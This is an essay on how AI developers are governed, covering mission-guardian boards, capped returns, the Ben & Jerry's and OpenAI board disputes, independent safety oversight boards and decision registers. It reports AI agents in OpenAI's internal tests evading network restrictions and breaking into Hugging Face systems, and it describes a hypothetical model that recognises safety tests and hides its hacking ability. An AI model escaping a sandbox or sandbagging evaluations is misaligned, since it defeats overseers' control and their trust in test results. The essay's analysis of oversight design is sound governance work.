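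Weiss also doubts that well-meaning directors will always know what to do. A director needs a deep understanding of the technology to judge whether an AI system that controls nuclear missiles might escape human control, while judging whether a music recommender will narrow people's tastes takes more knowledge of society than of code. Founders usually know far more about their technology than part-time directors can learn, and this matters most when the danger is technical. A director may even block a safe product because she suspects that the founders' assurances are self-serving. Appointing a specialist, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Paul Christiano, should help, but Christiano will still see much less of the daily work than the company's engineers.

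**Capped returns.** OpenAI abolished its caps on investors' profits in 2025, and Weiss's analysis suggests the public may have lost less than critics feared. A cap does little to restrain an investor who wants something other than a financial return. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups. Many such investors mainly want early access to technology or a customer for their computing services. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

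A cap on an owner's payout can also discourage spending on safety. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has two equal owners. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of the feature's cost. An owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. If the other owner's payout is capped at $50 million, that owner could lose $5 million but could not gain anything, and so has a financial reason to oppose it. A $5 million cap would leave the owner indifferent, and a $500 million cap would have no effect. The $50 million cap would also make its owner less keen on a reckless product that might double the company's value. Whether caps help on balance depends on which kind of proposal comes up more often.

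Weiss expects these structures to make it harder to attract money and talent. Investors may pay less for shares that come with little control, and founders may work less hard if outsiders can replace them over a debatable safety question. A study of Delaware PBCs found that they received 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, while venture capital firms made about 50,000 investments in all kinds of companies. Judging by its listing, Anthropic has not suffered much. This would not surprise Weiss, since both developers had famous founders whom investors were eager to back. The difficulty of attracting money and talent is a stronger argument against imposing the model on every startup than against the two developers that chose it.

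### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter worry about directors who, unlike those in Weiss's example, do not know when to compromise. They use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a mission, and describe them as "agents without principals". Investors in an ordinary company can replace a director who does badly and reward one who does well with stock. Investors cannot remove a guardian, and it is hard to design a bonus for benefiting humanity when nobody can measure the benefit.

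Such people might be too timid, as the other critics expect, but they might also be reckless or wrong. Fried and Reiter say an arrangement has failed when guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians intended, which they call "double trouble". They do not count harm to investors alone as a failure, because a guardian's job may require it.

They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count the first two as failures. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

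### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. By 1999 the company's stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to secure the deal.

Nine of the 11 seats went to independent directors, who would choose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one with the chief executive it appointed, and controlled the company's finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the "historical social mission" and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought would damage the brand.

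For about two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The board approved flavours that supported progressive causes. It later said that it had also saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, which the chief executive proposed to close in 2008, and that Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that closure would violate the social mission. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not.

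The dispute that ended this peace concerned Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. His licence also covered land that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to stop sales there, and Anuradha Mittal, who became its chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales in some places while selling elsewhere in the country, so ending sales beyond the 1967 borders probably meant leaving Israel too. The chief executive nevertheless added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that it had not agreed to this.

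At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund said it would sell $111 million of stock. Zinger sued, as did consumers in Israel and shareholders in the United States. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Unilever to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022, and the chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September.

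By then Unilever had settled with Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end. The June 2022 settlement gave him permanent ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories.

They sued Unilever a week later. They settled that December and won some concessions, including a promise to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose in consultation with Unilever. The two sides soon disagreed about her choices. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably in rejecting two of them, and the board sued again in November.

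Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would move its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and completed the spin-off in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two directors the parent company had appointed. Early in 2026, the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

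### Were these boards too strong?

Fried and Reiter blame the structure at Ben & Jerry's, but their own account allows other conclusions. The board worked tolerably for 20 years before it failed, and if the board's version of events is right, it saved a factory. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, so the $10 billion is a poor estimate of what the directors cost the company. A Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite linked Jope's departure to a "GSK debacle" as well as to Peltz's arrival. Unilever may also have had ordinary commercial reasons for leaving the ice cream business.

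It is also somewhat unclear which mission the directors set back. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott of Israel had no basis in the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan. If so, the directors failed at a goal they had chosen themselves. The case is good evidence that guardians can redefine a vague mission, which should worry anyone who relies on a phrase like "benefits all of humanity". It is weaker evidence that guardians damage the mission they started with.

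A bigger problem for Fried and Reiter's argument is that the board lost because it had too little power. It could announce that a licence would end, but Unilever could give the licensee what he needed anyway. The directors were also less secure than they seemed, since a new parent company removed them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that the legality of this is disputed, and that everybody had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years, which was long enough for them to do a lot of damage.

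The OpenAI case is open to the same objection. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors who dismissed Altman almost wiped out the investors' stakes, and that Altman returned while several safety-minded researchers eventually left. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the same events to argue that the board was too weak to resist OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. Both could be true, because a board can have the formal power to dismiss a CEO but lack the practical power to make the dismissal last. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, but they think the outcome matters more than the motive.

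Two cases cannot show how often guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that they always will. They doubt that OpenAI will have another crisis soon. Its current directors presumably got their seats partly because they seemed unlikely to repeat the first one, and they know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Rivals have also caught up, so slowing OpenAI alone would do the public less good. The risk should grow over decades as new directors arrive with concerns that nobody can foresee, just as no one in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight its owner over the Middle East.

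### Foundation-owned firms

Foundation-owned firms tend to be fairly profitable, and self-appointed boards have controlled some large companies without any such disaster. The Hershey Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

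Fried and Reiter set these examples aside because the people in charge want much the same thing as investors. The Hershey Trust needs Hershey's income to run a school, and its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit to other goals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated purposes include giving the company a stable basis and paying for medical research, and it too needs steady income. The OpenAI Foundation's mission may instead require it to stop a profitable project. Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but these companies have no outside investors who might object.

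The distinction is fair, but it narrows the argument. If Hershey and Novo Nordisk have done well, the fact that nobody can dismiss a board that chooses its own members is not enough to make it dangerous. The danger must come from combining that independence with a mission that costs money. We cannot judge whether the combination works from successful foundation-owned firms or from three companies with very different histories.

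Drawing on research on foundation-owned firms, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some distance from managers is valuable and that these firms flourish when foundation directors think of themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. Anthropic's trustees keep their distance by not sitting on the company's board. The chapter argues that they are unlikely to come to feel like owners, given one-year terms and early departures, although trustees can reappoint each other indefinitely. OpenAI lacks this distance because its two boards have nearly the same members.

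### What a failsafe costs

Fried and Reiter prefer the structure Anthropic had before its listing, with a failsafe that let stockholders overrule the trustees. They expect a failsafe to work mainly as a deterrent, because trustees and the directors they elect will avoid extreme decisions if they know investors could remove them.

The pre-listing charter that Fried and Reiter examined also limited the trust. The board might need the approval of 61% of its directors, or of a particular investor's representative, on certain matters. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could block such a decision but might not be able to make one alone.

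Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe makes trustees more likely to do too little. They think this is tolerable because most investors would not oppose the trustees "when humanity is actually at risk", and would fear public anger or government action if they did. This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but much less so when it is unlikely or experts disagree about it. Suppose a release would earn stockholders $40 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so trustees should oppose the release. If stockholders would bear 1% of the harm, their expected loss is only $1 billion, and they have a strong financial reason to remove the trustees.

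A failsafe can therefore be good for investors and bad for the public. Fried and Reiter, who write mainly about investors, say they do not know whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI. They also warn regulators not to expect many companies to adopt such guardians voluntarily. If only one or two do, less cautious rivals will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon.

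Critics who fear timid boards want to give directors more protection from investors, which would make a reckless board harder to stop. A failsafe that lets investors overrule directors makes a reckless board easier to stop but reduces that protection. The better choice depends on how often directors and investors are wrong, and on how much harm their mistakes do. Suppose directors block 100 releases over many years. They are right 60 times, preventing 10 units of harm each time, and wrong 40 times, losing 4 units of benefit each time. The net benefit is 440. Now suppose investors use a failsafe to overturn 30 of the 40 mistakes but also 20 of the 60 good decisions. Although investors are right in 30 of 50 cases, the net benefit falls to 360. If each good decision had prevented only 5 units of harm, the failsafe would have raised the net benefit from 140 to 160. The case for a failsafe thus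 gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger, so a failsafe is harder to justify at a company that warns of catastrophe.

Some improvements avoid this trade-off. A more precise mission would leave directors less room to pursue their own causes and make it easier to see when they had neglected their duty. OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts is limited to safety and security, although Fried and Reiter think those issues arise in so many AI projects that the limit may exclude little. Directors could also have technical staff who report to them rather than to management. That would help with the lack of expertise that worries Weiss and make both a reckless veto and a timid approval less likely.

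## Proposals for independent safety oversight boards

Technical staff and a more precise mission would help directors judge safety, but the same directors would still answer for the company's revenue. Some lawyers and AI governance researchers would instead have decisions about dangerous systems go to a safety oversight board, separate from management, which would review them and might be able to block them. The directors would keep control of budgets, pay and contracts, but in the more ambitious proposals they could not release a model that the oversight board had rejected.

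### Why one board may struggle to do both jobs

A board that divides a company's gains can settle most disputes by compromise. If employees want a bonus pool of $2 billion and investors want to limit it to $1 billion, $1.5 billion may keep both groups willing to stay. Compromise works less well for safety. If a test needs six months to reveal a fault, three months of testing may reveal nothing, and the company will have accepted a delay without making anybody safer.

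Even directors who are neutral among investors, employees, suppliers and customers may lean towards releasing a new model, because a release tends to benefit all of these groups.

Lévesque compared the leading AI companies and concluded that, whatever their legal structure, they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when financial interest conflicts with their mission. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but have no authority to stop it. The paper contrasts football, where players do not call their own fouls, with AI, where companies both build the systems and decide whether they are safe enough.

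These are good reasons to distrust directors' incentives, but they don't show that a separate body would have better incentives, or that a company under the same market pressure would listen to it. Fan and Nguyen would therefore keep safety oversight within the board. Under their proposal, state corporate law would require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, much as listed companies have audit committees. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. Management could not easily abolish a legally required committee, but a board that weighs profit would still make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee falls between the two models, since its members sit on the nonprofit's board and can halt a release.

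### What happened at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give an early account of how to design a separate body in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They use "ethics board" for any group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, but focus mainly on threats to many people's lives. They see such a board as an extra layer of defence that will often duplicate other people's work, which they think is acceptable when the stakes are high.

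Those proposing independent safety oversight boards had some discouraging examples to work from. In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which could only give advice. It was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google's employees petitioned against two members, another member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council, and Google shut it down a week after announcing it.

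*Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Meta's Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, traces the board to a period when Facebook alone decided what billions of users could post and people did not trust it to protect those users' rights. The board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays up. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but need not adopt. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), counts more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and reports that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

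That record is impressive for a body with no legal power over anyone else, but it mostly concerns individual posts. A company can obey every ruling on individual cases and still change the underlying rules. When Meta loosened its content rules in January 2025, board member Michael McConnell admitted that he and his colleagues had not known Meta was going to revise one of the standards, according to Fortune (2025).

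Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a limited liability company that hires the members. Meta cannot take back money it has paid in, but it is not obliged to keep paying indefinitely. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding, planned further cuts and might stop altogether after 2028. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. A month later, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* enough new money to keep the board running through 2028.

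Meta's Oversight Board would like to work for AI companies too. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that this would require changes to the board's legal documents, and that Meta had not moved forward with them. The board remains active. In October its co-chairs published a statement on Meta's handling of elections, including Brazil's (Oversight Board, 2026).

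Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve any highly capable model before either company deployed it. This gave each company a say over the other's deployments, but both made money from the same models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Requiring approval does little if a company can launch a product without anyone else noticing in time to stop it.

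### Remit and legal form

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a safety oversight board could advise the directors, review particular releases, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. They regard the release of a model as one of the best moments to intervene.

A board that reviews only public releases may act too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and such a board would have had no say over those tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an outside supervisor power over three kinds of action: starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox, which is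 a sealed test environment. A short list like this makes disputes about the board's authority less likely, though a company could still ask to set the thresholds so high that it never reaches them.

A developer could staff the board with its own employees, as Microsoft and Google DeepMind have done with similar bodies. Employees can more easily find out what is happening inside the company, but the company can disband the board, and its members may worry about their careers if they oppose a profitable product. An external board would be a separate legal entity under contract to the developer. It might serve several developers and learn from all of them.

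A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be liability for breach of contract. A company that expected to earn $5 billion from a release might ignore the board and pay a $500 million penalty. Writing the board's power into the company's charter, as Delaware law allows, could bind the company more firmly.

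### Who sits on it

Google's experience suggests that a bad choice of first members can end a board before it starts work. Meta used a special committee to choose its board's first members, while the directors of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, chose the members of its AI ethics board. A founding member of Meta's board acknowledges in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta selected them, among many others. Meta's board now recruits its own members.

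The rules for removing members also affect a board's independence. A member who needs the company to reappoint her has a reason not to block its most important product. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason to remove a member, and would not allow removal because of a member's decisions. Yoshino and Lemos favour fixed, staggered terms and criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees.

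These protections would create the kind of board members Fried and Reiter worry about, since no outsider could remove them. A board that can only hold back dangerous models could still misjudge the danger, but its members could do less damage than a director because they could not dismiss a chief executive or take up a political cause.

An oversight board also needs people who can judge a technical argument, and few such people work outside the developers. Lawyers and ethicists are easier to find. Members also need enough time to review the company's work. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, which might be enough to comment on a policy but not to examine a new model every few months. Full-time members would know much more, but few qualified people would give up their other work, and the company would have to pay them well.

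Other proposals would give the public a say. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people picked by lottery hear from experts before setting rules for AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) also recommends that developers consider democratic oversight of their decisions, as a way to share control without releasing dangerous models to the public. An assembly would be poorly equipped to judge whether a model could hack into a bank, but it could sensibly discuss how much risk the public should accept.

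### Information, money and publicity

An outside board depends heavily on what the company tells it. Managers might withhold a worrying result, send it late or bury it in a long report. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to use several sources of information, including internal auditors, trusted employees and outside firms that can test a model themselves. They also warn that the company's own safety teams may check less carefully if they assume the board will catch what they miss.

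A company can also influence the board through its funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues outline a body that would judge how well developers answer questions about who controls their systems. Developers and large investors would pay into a common fund, with two years of funding committed before the body published its first judgment. No contributor could provide more than 20%, so the fund would need at least five. A developer angry about a decision could withdraw at most a fifth of the budget, whereas Meta provides all of the Oversight Board's funding.

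Yoshino and Lemos want boards to publish their reasons, and companies to reply publicly to both binding decisions and advice. This would let outsiders see whether a board treats similar cases alike. Some details would have to stay secret, because explaining how a model could be used in an attack might help attackers. Just Security's contributor would also like Meta's oversight board to present its annual report directly to the company's directors and make it available to shareholders.

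### A model that worries two of five reviewers

The most important choice is whether the board can bind the company or only advise it. Suppose a developer's new model has passed all the company's tests for hacking ability. Three of the five outside reviewers are satisfied with the results, but two suspect that the model recognised the tests and hid what it could do, and they want a month of new tests. The company plans to release the model in ten days.

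If an oversight board is only advisory, the company's directors can release a model on schedule despite the reviewers' concerns. Reviewers who object have to persuade the directors, speak out or resign. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned in 2022, after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people who objected from the board.

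With a veto, the release goes ahead unless three reviewers vote to stop it. If only two want to stop it, they have ten days to convince a third, using information that comes mostly from the company. The company doesn't have to do anything for the release to go ahead, and it benefits if its documents arrive late.

If the company needs the board's approval, it needs three votes in favour, which it already has, so the model is still released on schedule. A veto and a right of approval produce the same result when every member votes and a simple majority decides. They differ when a member abstains, when the board cannot meet in time, or when the rules require a larger majority.

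| Situation | Advisory board | Board with a veto | Board whose approval is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote; three votes decide | Directors choose | Release | Release |
| One satisfied reviewer abstains; three votes decide | Directors choose | Release | Hold |
| The board cannot meet within ten days | Directors choose | Release | Hold |
| All five vote; four votes decide | Directors choose | Release | Hold |
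| **Who has to act** | The worried reviewers | The worried reviewers | The company |

In the last of these situations, the company has to win over one of the two worried reviewers, most obviously by running the tests they asked for. This is the best argument for requiring approval, since the company has the model, engineers and money to produce the missing evidence much more easily than two part-time reviewers can. If a veto needed four votes, the burden would instead fall on the worried reviewers, who would have to persuade two more colleagues.

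Minor procedural rules can also change the outcome. Meta's board decides by a majority of the members present. If the reviewers used the same rule with a quorum of three, and two satisfied reviewers were absent, the two worried reviewers could block the release by two votes to one.

The contract might also let the directors override the review board. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of directors at least as large as the majority behind the review board's decision. If the review board voted three to two (60%) to block the model, five of seven directors would have to vote to override it, because four would be only 57%.

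Giving every reviewer the power to halt a model, as any station can halt a rocket launch, would protect against a complacent majority, but it would also let one unusually anxious reviewer hold up everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. For example, if two reviewers were worried about a model, either might be able to hold it for two weeks, giving them time to run at least some tests, but they would need a third vote to extend the hold.

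### Supervisors inside the company

Reviewers could rely less on company reports if they worked in the company's offices. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Amodei cited bank supervision as a model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but think it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not decide whether to keep paying its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or stop the bank from paying dividends. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish has none of these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding, a timetable for taking concerns to the board and then to an outside body, and the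 power to stop the actions on their list. NASA similarly has a team with its own managers and budget check the software on which astronauts' lives depend.

Such oversight would not require a new law at first. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But a developer facing a costly halt to its work could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect lasting supervision to need legislation.

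Governments could place their own evaluators inside the companies, as some do at banks. This would solve the problem of who pays the evaluators and give them legal powers, but it would also expose safety decisions to politics. A Just Security contributor distrusts governments as well as companies, and cites the US Department of Defense's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Some commentators saw that decision as retaliation.

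Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a middle way in which the government would authorise several competing private bodies and developers could choose to join one. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. Ball expects private bodies to adapt faster than a single regulator. One danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The protection from lawsuits would also remove one reason for developers to be careful.

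Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision register as an easier first step for developers. Before an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would later add what happened. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely.

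In the example, the register would record that two reviewers had asked for more tests and which executive had released the model anyway. It would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues most want to see how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because many stops could mean either a vigilant supervisor or a careless company.

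A register cannot stop a release, and it may lead people to make whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if it turned out badly. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they may be somewhat optimistic about its value. A register is still an easy place to start, and a company can publish one without waiting for its rivals.

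### Capture, delay and legitimacy

Even with secure funding, overseers may lose their independence and come to see things as the company does, particularly if they used to work for it or hope to. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require supervisors to record their decisions not to act and to wait before taking a job with a company they had supervised, but accept that some dependence would remain.

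Supervisors may also fail to understand what they see. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Part-time outsiders would probably have taken longer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule, set in advance, about which checks must be complete before the next step. The numbers would show whether checking was falling behind, though not whether a model was safe.

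Whether a safety check justifies the delay depends on the risk and on what rivals do. Suppose that when two of five reviewers object, they are right one time in 20, and that the fault they fear would cause $20 billion of harm. Holding the model until someone finds the fault would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, so a month's delay that cost everyone $400 million would be worth it. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, much of that benefit would disappear. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the power to stop training and releases take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up. This is fairer to early signatories, but it lets the others block the power by refusing to sign.

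The members of these boards are unelected, and their decisions could keep a useful medicine or a valuable business tool from millions of people. Defenders can answer that a developer's chief executive is unelected too. Yoshino and Lemos would also tie a board to standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, uses international human rights law, which many countries have accepted.

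Human rights law is a better guide to whether a social media post should stay up than to whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. The second question seems to call for a public decision. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could set the acceptable level of risk, and a board of experts could judge whether a particular model exceeds it. The experts would still have a lot of discretion, because they would often disagree about whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

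## Are the people at risk part of the team the board serves?

Most of the people exposed to a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would never have worked for the AI developer, invested in it or sold it anything. Blair and Stout built their theory around people who choose to commit something to a company. Supporters of a balancing board and supporters of a mission-first board disagree first about what the board owes people who have made no such commitment.

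### Who is on the team

Blair and Stout define a corporation's interests as the joint welfare of the people who make firm-specific investments in it and agree to accept its internal decisions. In most public companies these are mainly executives, ordinary employees and shareholders. Creditors may also belong, and so may the local community if the company has strong ties to it. For example, a town that builds roads or schools to suit a factory cannot get its money back if the factory closes.

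Bratton thinks they were right not to draw up a complete list of team members. A long-term lender sinks money into a particular project, as a shareholder does, but Bratton doubts that it belongs on the team because it has a nearly complete contract and can force repayment. A supplier of specialised goods or a customer who depends on the company may have a better claim to membership. Outside the core groups, membership depends on the facts, and the board decides. This seems workable for banks and suppliers, who can complain or take their business elsewhere. It is less reassuring for people the company might injure, because the contributors the board already serves may gain from excluding them.

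Under the theory, contributors also have little reason to include the people at risk in the team. Employees who distrust a company can hold back their effort, but a fisherman who expects a factory to poison his river has nothing to withhold from it. The factory's contributors could share the profits fairly among themselves for decades without considering him.

Some of Blair and Stout's evidence is broader than their definition. They quote Frank Abrams, chairman of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who in 1946 included "the public at large" among the groups whose claims he had to balance. They also cite *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), in which an Illinois court let the Chicago Cubs refuse to install lights for night baseball, partly out of concern for the neighbourhood. But the court treated the neighbours largely as a source of future profit or loss to the Cubs, reasoning that a worse neighbourhood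 might eventually reduce attendance and the value of the ballpark.

### Has the public invested in AI?

Developers train their models partly on text, pictures and code by members of the public, and nobody can say how much each item added. Blair (2015), in *What must corporate directors do?*, includes the owners of intellectual property among those whose inputs a large company needs. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer fits that description, but someone who posted recipes online in 2012 does not fit it well, since she agreed to nothing and can still use her recipes as before. Although she may deserve payment for what the developer took, she has not made an investment that only this company can repay.

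Taxpayers funded a lot of the university research behind modern AI, but it helped every developer and is not specific to any of them. Anthropic cited research that benefits whole sectors as an example of a positive externality. Taxpayers could reasonably ask the industry for something in return, most obviously through taxes, but their funding is a weak reason for one company's board to treat them as members of its team.

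A town that builds a substation for one developer's data centre has a much better claim, because it closely matches Blair and Stout's example of roads and schools. But admitting the town might not make the board more careful, because as a contributor the town wants the data centre to be busy and may prefer that a model be released early. The people a model could harm live all over the world. Harper Ho, in *Team Production & the Multinational Enterprise*, asks whether the contributors to a global company include the local stakeholders of its affiliates in every country or only those close to the parent company. Even the wider answer covers only people with some connection to the business.

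Exposure to danger is another possible reason to count the public as a contributor, but it is not enough on its own, since it would also make a pedestrian a contributor to every car that might hit him. People who might die in an AI disaster do seem to bear much of the residual risk that Blair and Stout, in 2001, wanted directors to consider. Blair comes close to accepting exposure as a contribution in describing the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' gambles imposed risks on creditors and eventually on the taxpayers who bailed the banks out. But shareholders accept their risk in return for a chance of profit, whereas nobody offered to pay taxpayers for theirs or let them refuse it.

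The public has a stronger claim as a potential victim than as an investor. That claim does not depend on the theory.

### Release now or wait

Suppose a developer can release a model now or wait for more tests. The table gives the expected effect of each choice on contributors and the expected net harm (harm minus benefits) to everyone else.

| | Contributors | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
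| **Release now** | 40 | −25 | 15 |
| **Wait** | 30 | −5 | 25 |

A board that serves contributors releases the model, because they share 40 if it releases and 30 if it waits. A board that counts everyone, including the people at risk, waits. The first board need not be greedy or careless to choose release, and it may divide the 40 perfectly fairly among contributors.

If the two groups could bargain, they would also agree to wait. Waiting saves outsiders 20 and costs contributors 10, so a payment of 15 from outsiders to contributors would leave each group 5 better off. But the outsiders are billions of people, some of them not yet born, and each would prefer that someone else paid. They could also fairly object to paying a company not to endanger them.

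Bratton notes that economists judge a system of corporate governance by its payoff to everyone it affects, including "other third parties", and he finds the same aim in Blair and Stout's theory. In this example, waiting is better by the economists' standard, but release is better for the joint welfare of the people who invested and agreed.

Counting everyone does not always protect outsiders, either. If an early release earned contributors 100 instead of 40, the total would be 75, and a board that counted everyone would release the model. Outsiders would still lose 25 without compensation. Blair and Stout's treatment of essential team members is more protective, since each must receive more than it could get elsewhere or it will leave. If outsiders were full members with the same protection, contributors could not wait and keep their 30. They would have to pay outsiders more than 5 or not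 build the model.

### What the balancing duty adds

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, whether or not those people have invested or agreed to anything. This goes beyond Blair and Stout's theory. Gubler treats the legal form and the theory as different tools, because a business typically becomes a benefit corporation to pursue a social purpose. He thinks the form is a poor choice for a company that wants to maximise value for the whole firm but has no social mission.

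The duty does not set how much weight a board must give outsiders. If a board gives each unit of harm to outsiders a weight of *w* and each unit of gain to contributors a weight of 1, an early release is worth 40 − 25*w* and waiting is worth 30 − 5*w*, so waiting is better only if *w* is more than one half. A director who uses 0.4 values release at 30 and waiting at 28, and votes to release. Another who uses 0.6 values release at 25 and waiting at 27, and votes to wait. Both have considered the people at risk, and if they were informed and disinterested, both have probably done their duty. The people at risk also cannot vote against the first director at the next election.

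It is also unclear when a danger makes someone "materially affected". A family whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre can easily argue that it qualifies. The argument is harder for a person who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an attack that a model makes easier, if the attack has not yet happened.

### Harm that a board cannot divide

A board can settle a dispute over bonuses by compromise, but it cannot limit how much of the harm from a pandemic falls on suppliers. It also cannot compensate the dead, and a disaster large enough to destroy the company would leave no money for the survivors.

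The figure of 25 in the example hides this difference. It could be a certain loss of 25 in wages, which the company could repay, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing 25,000, which it probably could not. The expected harm is the same, but the board can correct an unfair result afterwards only in the first case.

Blair and Stout could accept a wasteful board because contributors might still gain overall, but an irreversible catastrophe would wipe out those gains. Waiting can also do permanent harm, such as when patients die before a model helps to find a treatment. But a board that waits can usually still release the model later, whereas it may be unable to undo the damage from a release.

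Small risks also add up. If developers make 200 releases, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, even though every board might have a respectable argument for its own release. To weigh such a risk properly, a board would have to count everything the catastrophe would take away, including the benefits of all later technology and the lives of people not yet born. Directors who consider one product at a time could easily leave most of that out.

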